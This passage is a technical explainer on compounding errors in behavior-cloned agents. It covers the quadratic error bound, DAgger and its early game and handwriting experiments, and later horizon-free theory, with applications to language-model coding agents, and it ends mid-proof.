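# Compounding errors in behavior-cloned agents and on-policy distillation as a remedy

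## Learning to act by copying an expert

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to do a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert may be a human driver or a planning program, and in recent work on language models it is usually a larger, more capable model. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists uses including early self-driving vehicles, helicopter flight, robot control, game playing and text generation. The simplest method, behavior cloning, turns the recordings into pairs of situations and responses, and trains the system to predict the response from the situation.

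Behavior cloning trains an agent on recordings of an expert, which cover only the situations the expert got into. If the agent makes a mistake, it can end up in a situation the recordings don't cover, where its training gives it little guidance and it is likely to make another mistake. On-policy distillation, a newer method, tries to fix this old weakness by letting the agent act for itself while the expert scores each step. How much of the weakness this removes, and on how long a task, is an open empirical question with some bearing on AI regulation.

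### Policies, states and trajectories

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible *action* in each *state*. The state is the information the policy uses to choose an action. Today the policy is nearly always a neural network. One attempt at a task produces a *trajectory*, an alternating sequence of states and actions, which is also called a rollout when a model generates it. The number of steps is the *horizon*, written T. The *teacher*, or expert, provides the examples, and the *student* is the model that learns from them.

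To clone a teacher, a developer cuts its trajectories into pairs of a state and the action the teacher took there, then adjusts the student until it gives those actions high probability. In the notation of Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, with the usual loss written out, the student minimizes

$$\sum_{s} d_{\pi_e}(s)\,\sum_{a} \pi_e(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}.$$

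Here $\pi_e$ is the teacher's policy and $\pi_\theta$ the student's. The logarithm is zero when the student assigns probability 1 to the teacher's action, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The formula averages this term over $d_{\pi_e}$, the distribution of states that the teacher visits. This is a problem because once the student acts for itself, it visits states from its own distribution, $d_{\pi_\theta}$, which does not appear in the formula.

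Most supervised learning has no such gap. For example, a classifier that mislabels one photograph does not change which photograph comes next. But a policy's actions affect its later inputs, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) starts from this problem.

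### The ALVINN driving network

Dean Pomerleau ran into the problem at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera images. The version in his original paper, *ALVINN*, learned from 1,200 simulated road scenes and then drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through woods. Pomerleau hoped to train on a real person's driving instead, but warned in the paper that the network would need examples of getting back to the center of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

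A careful driver supplies very few examples of steering back from off center. Pomerleau's later *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes creating them in software. The software shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 0.25 meters, seven to the left and seven to the right, producing 14 extra views in which the van appeared off center. It then adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each view. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

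This worked because anyone who knows how far the van is from the center can use geometry to calculate which way it should turn. Nobody has a formula for the right next command after an arbitrary wrong edit to a large program, so a competent person or model has to look at the result and decide.

### Language models as cloned policies

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Viewed as a policy, its state is the text so far (the *prefix*), and its action is the next token, which is added to the end of the text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that, on this view, ordinary next-token training is a special case of behavior cloning. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same training on a chosen set of examples. When a teacher wrote those examples, the fine-tuned student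 is a behavior-cloned policy in the full sense, because it is trained with the loss above on the teacher's states.

An agent also interacts with an environment. It searches files, runs commands or clicks on web pages, and the environment returns text. Li and colleagues treat a *turn*, the reasoning together with the tool call, as the action. The state is the task prompt plus every earlier action and everything the environment returned. Each turn contains many token-level actions, so a session's length can be measured in tokens or in turns. Software repair, the task in Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, can take up to 80 turns.

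The training loss is computed on individual tokens, but the agent succeeds or fails on the whole task. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on web agents, notes that standard fine-tuning gives every token in a response the same weight, whether it is part of the command the agent executes or filler in its reasoning. A student can therefore predict nearly all of a teacher's session well and still miss the one token that determines which file it opens.

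### A repair session that goes wrong

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a student coding agent on a thousand flawless repair sessions. In each one, the teacher finds the file with the bug, edits it, runs the tests and submits the fix. The student gets a new bug in a codebase with two similarly named files and edits the wrong one. The tests fail with an error message that no demonstration contained. The student repeats the edit, gets the same message, and tries the edit a third time.

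The wrong edit itself is an ordinary prediction error. The session had looked like the training data up to that point, but the student still predicted the wrong action. More demonstrations or a larger student should make such errors rarer.

After the edit, the student is in a state that the teacher's sessions did not cover. This is an example of *covariate shift*, a difference between the distribution of states in the teacher's sessions and the distribution the student encounters. A student with enough general knowledge of programming might still act well, by reading the message and undoing the edit. Lauffer and colleagues observe that the shift has two parts for language-model agents. The codebase has changed, and so has the history that the model conditions on, which now includes the student's own mistaken reasoning.

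Researchers working on text generation encountered the same problem. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called it *exposure bias*. In training, the model predicts each word from the true previous words, but in use it has only its own. One early remedy mixed the model's own words into the input during training and kept the old transcript as the target. Ranzato and colleagues report that this usually improves the generated text, but that the target may no longer fit what the model has written. If the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the target for the next position is "walk" again. A target that fits has to come from a source that takes account of what the model wrote. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, analyzed exposure bias as an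 imitation-learning problem. They found that it does make errors accumulate, and that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts given text, doesn't capture the accumulation. This can happen with the repair agent because a test set of flawless teacher sessions contains no wrong edits, so the agent could score well on it and still do almost anything after a wrong edit.

*Compounding error* means that one mistake makes the next more likely. Longer tasks also offer more chances to make a mistake, even when errors don't compound. For example, a student that errs independently on 1% of steps has about a 60% chance of completing a 50-step session without a mistake, and makes half a mistake on average. If every step after the first mistake were also wrong, the chance of a session without mistakes would still be about 60%, but the average number of mistakes would rise to about 11.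 Real agents presumably fall between these two cases. A drop in success on longer tasks is therefore weak evidence of compounding. Comparing how often the student errs before and after its first mistake would provide better evidence.

Real sessions also fail this way. In one transcript from Lauffer and colleagues, the student spent its first 29 turns failing to find the bug. An expert model then took over with the same history and solved the problem, so the student had been stuck in a position that was still recoverable. The team also had GPT-5 sort the failures of a 32-billion-parameter student that had learned from 2,000 sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the failures with no submitted patch, 58% involved getting stuck in a loop. Edits to the wrong file made up only 2.7% of the failures with a submitted patch, so the imaginary agent's ending is more typical than its first mistake. It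 is less clear how much of the looping comes from cloning, because open models of this kind tend to repeat themselves anyway, most often by reading through files chunk after chunk.

### Measuring the distance from teacher to student

Training requires a measure of how far the student is from the teacher in a given state, usually computed from *log-probabilities*. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 0.01 becomes −4.61. The probability of a whole turn is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

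The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is an average difference in log-probability between two distributions. It is zero when they are identical. It comes in two directions, depending on whose tokens the average runs over:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a p_{\text{teacher}}(a)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(a)}{p_{\text{student}}(a)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a p_{\text{student}}(a)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(a)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(a)}.$$

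Imagine a point in the repair session where only two tokens are possible, "search" and "edit".

| | Teacher (search, edit) | Student (search, edit) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student neglects a token the teacher uses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Student uses a token the teacher avoids | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the top row the forward KL is 0.5 × log(0.50/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.50/0.01), or −0.34 + 1.96. The large term comes from "edit", which the teacher picks half the time and the student only 1% of the time. Reverse KL is smaller here because it weights "edit" by the student's 1%. In the bottom row the student puts half its probability on a token the teacher almost never picks, so reverse KL is larger. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026), a paper on a variant of on-policy distillation, describes the difference as coverage against concentration. Forward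 KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might do, while reverse KL pushes it to keep to things the teacher would do.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Under forward KL, the student spreads over both peaks and puts more probability on the region between them, where the teacher puts little. Under reverse KL, the student concentrates near one peak and misses the other.

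Cloning minimizes forward KL because, as Song and Zheng show, its cross-entropy loss equals the forward KL plus a term that depends only on the teacher. On-policy distillation commonly uses reverse KL, which is convenient to estimate from text the student wrote. For each token the student produced, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's. In the bottom row of the table, the penalty is 3.91 if the student writes "edit" and −0.68 if it writes "search", for an average of 1.61.

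Cloning and on-policy distillation thus tend to differ both in whose states they train on and in the direction in which they measure KL divergence. If a comparison changes both, its results can't be attributed to either one alone. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) separated their effects on the entropy of the student's output, which is how spread out its choices are. It trained a small Qwen3 model on math problems with several teachers. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the student trained on the teacher's text or its own. Switching from the teacher's text to the student's also raised entropy, but the effect was two to three times smaller.

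### Learning from outcomes instead

Reinforcement learning from outcomes needs no expert to copy. The student attempts the task, the attempt is checked for success (for a repair, whether the tests pass), and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Since the student trains on states it reached itself, this largely removes the mismatch behind covariate shift. However, a session of 80 turns may produce only a single pass or fail, which doesn't show which turn went wrong, and a weak student may never pass at all. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by playing without a coach, and cloning to watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches. DAgger, the 2011 algorithm of Ross and colleagues, and on-policy distillation both aim to combine the advantages of the two methods by giving the student expert feedback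 on its own attempts.

### Why this matters for limits on training compute

Some governments use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). When a student model is trained to copy a teacher model, such rules typically count only the student's training run, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. A cap on training compute may therefore limit agency less than the threshold suggests, with agency here meaning the ability to finish tasks of many dependent steps and recover from mistakes along the way. A developer under the cap could train a small student to copy that ability from a much larger teacher. The cap would limit agency more effectively if copying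 passed on the teacher's good opening moves but not its ability to recover.

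## The quadratic error bound, DAgger and their first tests

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when a cloned student acts for itself, the gap between its performance and the expert's can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the task's length. A year later, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that reduces this growth to linear, but only on tasks where the expert could recover from the student's mistakes.

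### Where the T² comes from

Suppose every step of a task has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for each step a car spends off the road and 0 otherwise. Write J(π) for the total cost that a policy π can expect over T steps, and π* for the expert's policy. A mistake is any step on which the student's action differs from the expert's. If ε is the student's mistake rate, averaged over the states the expert visits, then

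$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The proof compares the student with a deterministic expert that starts in the same state and faces the same random draws, so the environment responds identically to both for as long as they act identically.

1. Until its first mistake, the student is in exactly the state the expert would be in. The chance that the first mistake comes at step i is therefore at most ε<sub>i</sub>, the student's mistake rate on the states the expert reaches at step i.
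2. The chance that the student has made a mistake by step t is at most ε<sub>1</sub> + … + ε<sub>t</sub>. This sum is never more than Tε, because ε is the average of the T rates.
3. Before any mistake, the student and the expert pay the same cost. After one, the proof assumes the worst: the student pays 1 on every step and the expert pays 0. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most Tε.
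4. Adding this up over T steps gives T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the student can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a single mistake can affect. A student that errs equally often at every step does about half as badly as the bound allows, because its later mistakes affect fewer steps. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), a set of notes on a lecture by Bagnell, gives εT(T−1)/2 for this case. Only a student that makes all its mistakes on the first step reaches the full T²ε.

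With a 1% mistake rate and 80 steps, the bound is 64, out of a maximum possible cost of 80. At 100 steps the bound is 100, which is uninformative because no policy can have a higher cost than that. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore writes the bound as the smaller of T and εT². To guarantee an extra cost of at most 1, a developer would need a mistake rate of one in 10,000 over 100 steps, or one in a million over 1,000 steps.

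The quadratic bound applies to costs that add up over a task, such as wasted turns or wrong actions. Many tasks for language-model agents end in a single pass or fail, and for these the same proof gives a bound that grows with T rather than T². *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019), a paper on judging robot policies from recorded data, adapts the 2010 argument to tasks where the cost is 0 until the final step and then either 0 or 1. Only the last term of the sum remains, so the chance of failure is at most Tε. For an 80-turn repair session with a 1% mistake rate per turn, this allows a failure rate of up to 80%, which is still a poor guarantee.

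Both results also measure error by counting disagreements with the expert. Later theory instead uses the logarithmic loss that language models train on, and its conclusions differ considerably.

### Kääriäinen's sequence example

Matti Kääriäinen had already shown in a 2006 talk that the quadratic growth allowed by the worst-case bound can actually happen. In his setting, a student labels a sequence of T items with 0 or 1, using the current item and the previous label. The student is given the correct previous label in training but has to use its own prediction at test time, which is a case of exposure bias.

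One simple version reproduces his formula. Let each item indicate whether the label should stay the same or flip, and let the student misread this with probability ε. A single misreading makes the current label wrong. Every label after it is wrong too, because the student goes on applying correct instructions to a wrong starting point, until a second misreading happens to cancel the first. If q<sub>t</sub> is the chance that label t is wrong, then

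$$q_t = q_{t-1}(1-\varepsilon) + (1-q_{t-1})\,\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_t = \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t}{2}.$$

Adding up the q<sub>t</sub> gives the expected number of wrong labels:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

With ε = 1%, the formula gives these values:

| Length T | Wrong labels if errors did not persist (Tε) | Wrong labels in Kääriäinen's example | Bound T²ε |
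|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 476 | 10,000 |

In the first row the growth is quadratic, at about half the bound. By the last row the student is wrong nearly half the time, which is no better than guessing. A reply under *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*, a post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, explains that on long sequences the propagating errors meet and cancel. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) gives the formula and says it is about T/2 for small ε or large T. This is right for large T, but for a fixed length the number of wrong labels falls to zero as ε does. The formula is close to T/2 when T is large compared with 1/ε.

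The blog post also notes that a student makes only Tε errors if it predicts each label from the whole input and ignores its earlier predictions. This requires all the inputs to exist in advance, as they do in a fixed sequence. An agent can't do this because its next input doesn't exist until it acts.

Kääriäinen's example, at least in the version above, is also harsh because later items contain no hint that the running label is wrong. A coding agent usually gets some hint of a mistake, such as a failed test.

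### Earlier attempts to train on the student's own states

It is hard to train the student on the states it will visit, because those states depend on the student, which changes with training.

Ross and Bagnell's first remedy, in 2010, was forward training, which trains a separate policy for each time step. The developer trains a policy for step 1 by ordinary cloning, runs it, asks the expert what to do in the resulting states, trains a policy for step 2 on the answers, and so on. Each policy then learns from exactly the states it will face. But an 80-step task needs 80 policies, trained in order, and they can't be used until the last one is finished.

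Their other algorithm, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), starts with the expert's policy and gradually mixes in trained students. Each round trains a new student on the states the current mixture visits, then moves a little probability from the expert to the new student. At the end, the developer removes the expert and rescales the students' probabilities to sum to one. SMILe was modeled on SEARN, which Daumé and colleagues developed for tasks such as labeling sequences and summarizing documents. SEARN also moves gradually from an ideal policy to a learned one, but it scores each possible action by playing out the rest of the sequence and measuring the loss.

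Changing the policy gradually takes many rounds. SEARN's guarantee calls for 2T³ ln T rounds, which is about nine million for a 100-step task, though Daumé and colleagues call these settings pessimistic and stop much earlier in practice. SMILe's guarantee needs on the order of T² log T rounds. The final policy also chooses at random among all the students trained along the way, including the early bad ones. With the setting that Ross and colleagues used in their 2011 comparison, the first student, trained by plain behavior cloning, still chooses about 11% of the actions after 20 rounds, while the newest chooses about 1.5%.

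### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger still asks the expert about the states the student visits, but it no longer chooses at random among policies trained in different rounds. Ross and colleagues write π̂<sub>i</sub> for the student in round i and β<sub>i</sub> for a mixing weight between 0 and 1.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any student π̂<sub>1</sub>.
2. In round i, form the acting policy π<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>i</sub>π* + (1 − β<sub>i</sub>)π̂<sub>i</sub>. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability β<sub>i</sub>, and otherwise the student does.
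3. Run π<sub>i</sub> on the task for T steps, as many times as the budget allows.
4. For every state visited, record the action the expert would take there, whoever actually acted.
5. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to D.
6. Train the next student, π̂<sub>i+1</sub>, on all of D.
7. After N rounds, return whichever student does best in validation.

Usually β<sub>1</sub> = 1, so the expert does all the acting in the first round and the first trained student is an ordinary clone. In the simplest version, β is 0 from then on. It can also shrink by a constant factor each round (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on). The gradual decrease keeps a weak early student from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never reach. The theory only requires that the average of the β<sub>i</sub> go to zero.

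If the repair agent edits the wrong file in round 2, the expert reads the resulting history and gives the action it would take next, perhaps undoing the edit. The student doesn't have to take that action at the time, but the history and the action are added to D as a pair. The next student then trains on an example of recovery, which the expert's own flawless sessions don't contain. Researchers have since adapted this loop to language-model agents, with a stronger model as the expert.

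DAgger requires an expert who can give the correct action in any state the student reaches, so recordings alone are not enough. A person may find it awkward to say how they would steer while somebody else's steering determines what they see.

### Why retraining on everything works

It isn't obvious that the loop should settle down, because each new student visits new states, which leaves the dataset it learned from slightly out of date. Ross and colleagues address this by treating DAgger as *online learning*, a kind of repeated game.

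In each round i of the game, the student commits to a policy π̂<sub>i</sub> before seeing that round's loss function ℓ<sub>i</sub>, then incurs the loss ℓ<sub>i</sub>(π̂<sub>i</sub>). The loss functions can change arbitrarily between rounds, and an adversary may even choose them. The student's average *regret* is its average loss minus that of the single policy that does best over all the rounds in hindsight. An algorithm has *no regret* if its average regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

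To fit DAgger into the game, let ℓ<sub>i</sub>(π) be the error of policy π on the states that student i visited. Take the simple version, in which the student acts alone after the first round. Retraining on all the data so far means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over the past rounds, a strategy known as follow-the-leader. For suitable loss functions this strategy has no regret, so

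$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat{\pi}_i) \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

Here γ<sub>N</sub> is the average regret, which goes to zero, and ε<sub>N</sub> is the error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds. Each term on the left is a student's error on the states it visited itself, which cloning doesn't control. The smallest of N numbers can't be larger than their average, so at least one student has an error of at most ε<sub>N</sub> + γ<sub>N</sub> on its own states.

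Intuitively, as Duisterhof and colleagues explain, each new batch is a smaller share of the dataset, so each retraining changes the student less. Once the student has nearly stopped changing, the states in the dataset resemble those it will visit next.

The argument guarantees at least one good student in the sequence, but it may not be the last, so the algorithm ends with a validation step. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* studies a close relative of DAgger and gives a simple example in which the sequence of policies diverges.

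The proof also has two conditions. The first is a strongly convex loss, which is roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Linear models can have such losses but neural networks do not, so for a language model the theorem is a good reason to try the method, not a guarantee. The second is that ε<sub>N</sub> is small, which means that some policy the student can represent must imitate the expert well on all the collected states at once. This can be harder than imitating the expert on its own path, because students that stray from that path collect a wider range of states.

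### Recoverability and the bound uTε

How well a low error rate on the student's own states translates into low cost depends on *recoverability*, written u. If the student takes one action and the expert then finishes the task, the total remaining cost may be higher than if the expert had acted from the start. The largest such increase, over every state the student can reach and every action there, is u.

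The proof switches from expert to student one step at a time. Let π<sub>1:t</sub> be the combined policy in which the student acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Then π<sub>1:0</sub> is the expert and π<sub>1:T</sub> is the student, and the gap between them is a sum of T small changes:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi_{1:t}) - J(\pi_{1:t-1})\right].$$

Look at one term. Under both policies the student acts for the first t−1 steps, so both arrive at step t with the same distribution of states, which is the student's. At step t, the student chooses the action under one policy and the expert chooses it under the other. From then on the expert acts under both. If the two would choose the same action, the costs are equal. If not, which happens with some probability ε<sub>t</sub>, the difference is at most u. Each term is therefore at most uε<sub>t</sub>,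 and the sum gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

For each mistake, the proof adds u to the bound, as if the expert took over immediately afterward, and it counts any later mistakes separately. This is valid because ε now measures mistakes in all the states the student reaches, including the bad ones.

That also means ε is now the error rate on the student's own states, rather than on the expert's states as in the cloning bound. A developer can measure the rate on the expert's states from held-out recordings, but measuring it on the student's states requires running the student and asking the expert for the correct actions. The rate on the student's states may well be larger. With T = 100 and u = 2, the DAgger bound stays below the cloning bound as long as the error rate on the student's states is less than 50 times the rate on the expert's. That is a lot of room, but a student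 that is 99% accurate on the expert's path and fails everywhere else would reach that limit.

Duisterhof and colleagues contrast walking across a flat field with walking along a narrow ridge. The walker may misstep equally often in both places, but a misstep on the field causes a brief delay, while one on the ridge can be fatal. In software, undoing an edit under version control takes a few turns, so u is small. After an agent deletes the only copy of a file, no expert can finish the job, and u can be as large as the number of steps left. When u = T, the bound is T²ε again, and DAgger loses its theoretical advantage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm that queries an expert interactively can improve on cloning.

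Recoverability also affects how many demonstrations are needed. For a task with |S| possible states and N recorded trajectories, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* bounds the performance gap between the cloned policy and the expert by |S|T²/N, up to a constant. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) bounds the gap for DAgger by u|S|T/N under recoverability. To keep the same guarantee on a task twice as long, cloning needs four times as many trajectories, whereas DAgger needs twice as many if u stays the same.

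On a pass-or-fail task, u is the most that one wrong action can reduce the expert's chance of success. Suppose a wrong turn in an 80-turn repair never lowers that chance by more than 5 percentage points. A student that errs on 1% of its own turns then fails at most 4 percentage points more often than the expert. If a single wrong turn can ruin the repair, the bound rises to 80 percentage points.

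DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, however serious the consequences. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem with the example of learning to drive near a cliff. Once a student has driven straight off the edge, it can easily match the expert, who would also hold the wheel straight in midair. Suppose the student goes over at step 1 of 100 and agrees with the expert from then on. Its error rate is 1%. A student that stays on the road but steers slightly differently from the expert on five harmless occasions has an error rate of 5%, so it ranks worse by DAgger's measure than the student that drove off the cliff.

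Their fix, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains the student on the expert's costs instead of its actions. The student drives until a random moment and tries an action, and the expert then takes over and finishes the task. The cost from that moment on becomes the training label, so actions that lead over the cliff get high-cost labels. This can fail when the expert is much better than the student could ever be. Suppose the expert takes a short road between two cliffs, and no policy the student can represent stays on it, though some could manage a longer, safer road. AggreVaTe may still teach the student to take the short road, because the labels measure how well the expert would do there, not how well the student would.

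### Racing, platform jumping and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. All the students were linear models, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs. In the games, every method got the same amount of labeled data per round, so if DAgger beats cloning there, the difference must come from which states the labels cover. But each test used one task length or a narrow range of lengths, so the tests did not measure whether cost grows with T or with T².

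The racing game was Super Tux Kart. The kart moved at a fixed speed around a track floating in space, and the student only had to steer, five times a second, from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labeled images. Performance was measured by the number of times the kart fell off the track per lap.

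Cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps. The laps were nearly all alike and, as with ALVINN's drivers, rarely showed a recovery. SMILe did better than cloning, but after 20 rounds the kart still fell off about twice a lap. Ross and colleagues attributed this partly to the random choice among policies, some of them bad. This is plausible because the kart made five decisions a second, so the first-round clone would have been chosen to steer about once every two seconds. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

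A linear model could therefore drive this track without falling, but cloning failed to find one that did. This is strong evidence that covariate shift caused the cloned model's falls, on this track and with this driver. The game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, which limited the effect of a mistake. The test used a single human expert, so it doesn't show how well DAgger works when several experts would steer differently in the same spot.

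In Super Mario Bros., a harder test, the student chose five times a second which of four buttons to press (left, right, jump and speed), using 27,152 yes-or-no features describing the last few images, its last six actions and Mario's condition. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. Training again ran for 20 rounds, each adding 5,000 labeled examples. The score was the average distance Mario covered before dying, finishing or running out of time in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

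The clone typically failed by walking Mario up to an obstacle and staying pressed against it. The planner always jumped well ahead of an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right next to one, and adding more recordings didn't help. The iterative methods eventually learned to get unstuck because their students got stuck during training and the planner labeled those states with actions that would free Mario. The clone's behavior resembles the loops that Lauffer and colleagues found in coding agents, though those loops could also come from language models' habit of repeating themselves, which Mario's controller didn't have.

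The Mario student's inputs included its own recent actions, which may also have contributed to its errors. A student can learn to repeat its last action because a smooth expert usually does. Some researchers treat this as a separate problem, in which the student mistakes correlation for causation. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that it is only a more visible case of covariate shift caused by feedback. The Mario test can't separate the two explanations, but DAgger helps with both, since the planner's labels break the pattern of repeating the last action.

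DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980 when the student acted alone after the first round, and 3,030 when β halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional help from the planner freed a stuck Mario early on and so produced more varied data, but a gap of under 2% is weak evidence for mixing. Too much help clearly slowed learning. When β shrank by only a tenth each round, scores were still rising at round 20. The planner was then still making about 20 of the roughly 150 decisions in a completed stage, so the dataset did not yet reflect how the student behaves alone.

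DAgger beat SMILe and every setting of SEARN, but 3,030 is only about 70% of a stage, at a difficulty that Ross and colleagues describe as fairly easy for an average human player. A linear model whose only input is a grid around Mario probably can't copy a planner that simulates the future, whatever states it trains on. Some mistakes also couldn't be corrected, because falling into a gap ended the run. The large improvement over cloning came at least partly from a mistake that the expert could correct with one jump.

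In the handwriting test, the student read words one letter at a time, from left to right. The data held about 6,600 words from 150 writers, with more than 52,000 letters. Ross and colleagues trained the students on nine tenths of the words and tested them on the rest, repeating this so that each tenth was used once for testing. The correct transcription served as the expert. It gave the exact answer for any state without extra labeling, because the right letter doesn't depend on what the student predicted before it.

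| Training method | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Each letter separately | 82% |
| Cloning, with the correct previous letter as an extra input | 83.6% |
| DAgger, with the student's own previous letter as an extra input | 85.5% |

DAgger removed about an eighth of the errors that remained under cloning, a much smaller effect than in the games. Compounding was evidently mild in this dataset. Its words average only eight letters, and the student sees an image of each letter, so a misread letter need not cause errors in the ones after it. Even the clone, which had to rely on its own earlier guesses at test time, did better than the model that ignored earlier guesses.

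SEARN's most aggressive setting, which replaces the whole policy every round, was unstable in Mario but matched DAgger on handwriting. Ross and colleagues explain that it worked on handwriting because only a small part of the input depended on the student's earlier output (26 of 154 inputs, by their description of the features). In contrast, after a few turns, most of a language-model agent's input can be text it wrote and the results of its commands.

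## Later theory on when offline imitation fails

The quadratic bound starts from a given error rate per step and works out how much damage that rate could do. It leaves open what error rate a student actually reaches when it trains on complete trajectories. Foster and colleagues took up this question in 2024 and found that, under certain conditions, the guarantee for behavior cloning doesn't get worse with the length of the task at all. There are three conditions:

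- The total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and a fixed number R, however long the task is. On a pass-or-fail task, R is 1.
- The student can represent the expert's policy exactly.
- The same parameters choose the action at every step, as they do in a language model.

Later papers have examined what happens when the student can't match the expert, when the expert makes random mistakes, and when actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles.

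### Cloning as maximum likelihood on whole trajectories

Foster and colleagues analyzed ordinary cloning with the logarithmic loss. Their new idea was to treat each trajectory as a single data point. The probability that a policy π produces a trajectory τ is

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The p terms describe the environment and are the same for every policy. Minimizing the log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable as wholes. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation, and standard results limit how far its answer can be from the truth. The limit applies to the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 2 when they don't overlap:

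$$D_H^2 = \sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}(\tau)}-\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}(\tau)}\right)^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here n is the number of recorded trajectories, |Π| is the number of policies the student could learn, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, so another measure of complexity has to replace log |Π|. For linear policies, that measure is roughly the number of features.

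For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues then show that the student's reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4R times this distance. With slightly different constants, the result is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where J now stands for expected reward instead of cost. T does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations of a pass-or-fail task and δ = 5%, the student's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's. With 10,000 demonstrations the limit is 1.4 points. Both figures are the same for a task of 10 steps and a task of 10,000.

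The proof has three steps.

1. Call an attempt bad if the student and the expert would disagree at least once along the way. An attempt without disagreement earns what the expert would have earned, and a bad one loses at most R. The shortfall is therefore at most R times the chance of a bad attempt.
2. This chance is the same whether the student or the expert is acting, because both are in the same states until they first disagree. The argument can therefore switch from the student's states to the expert's at no cost.
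3. The chance of a bad attempt is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance.

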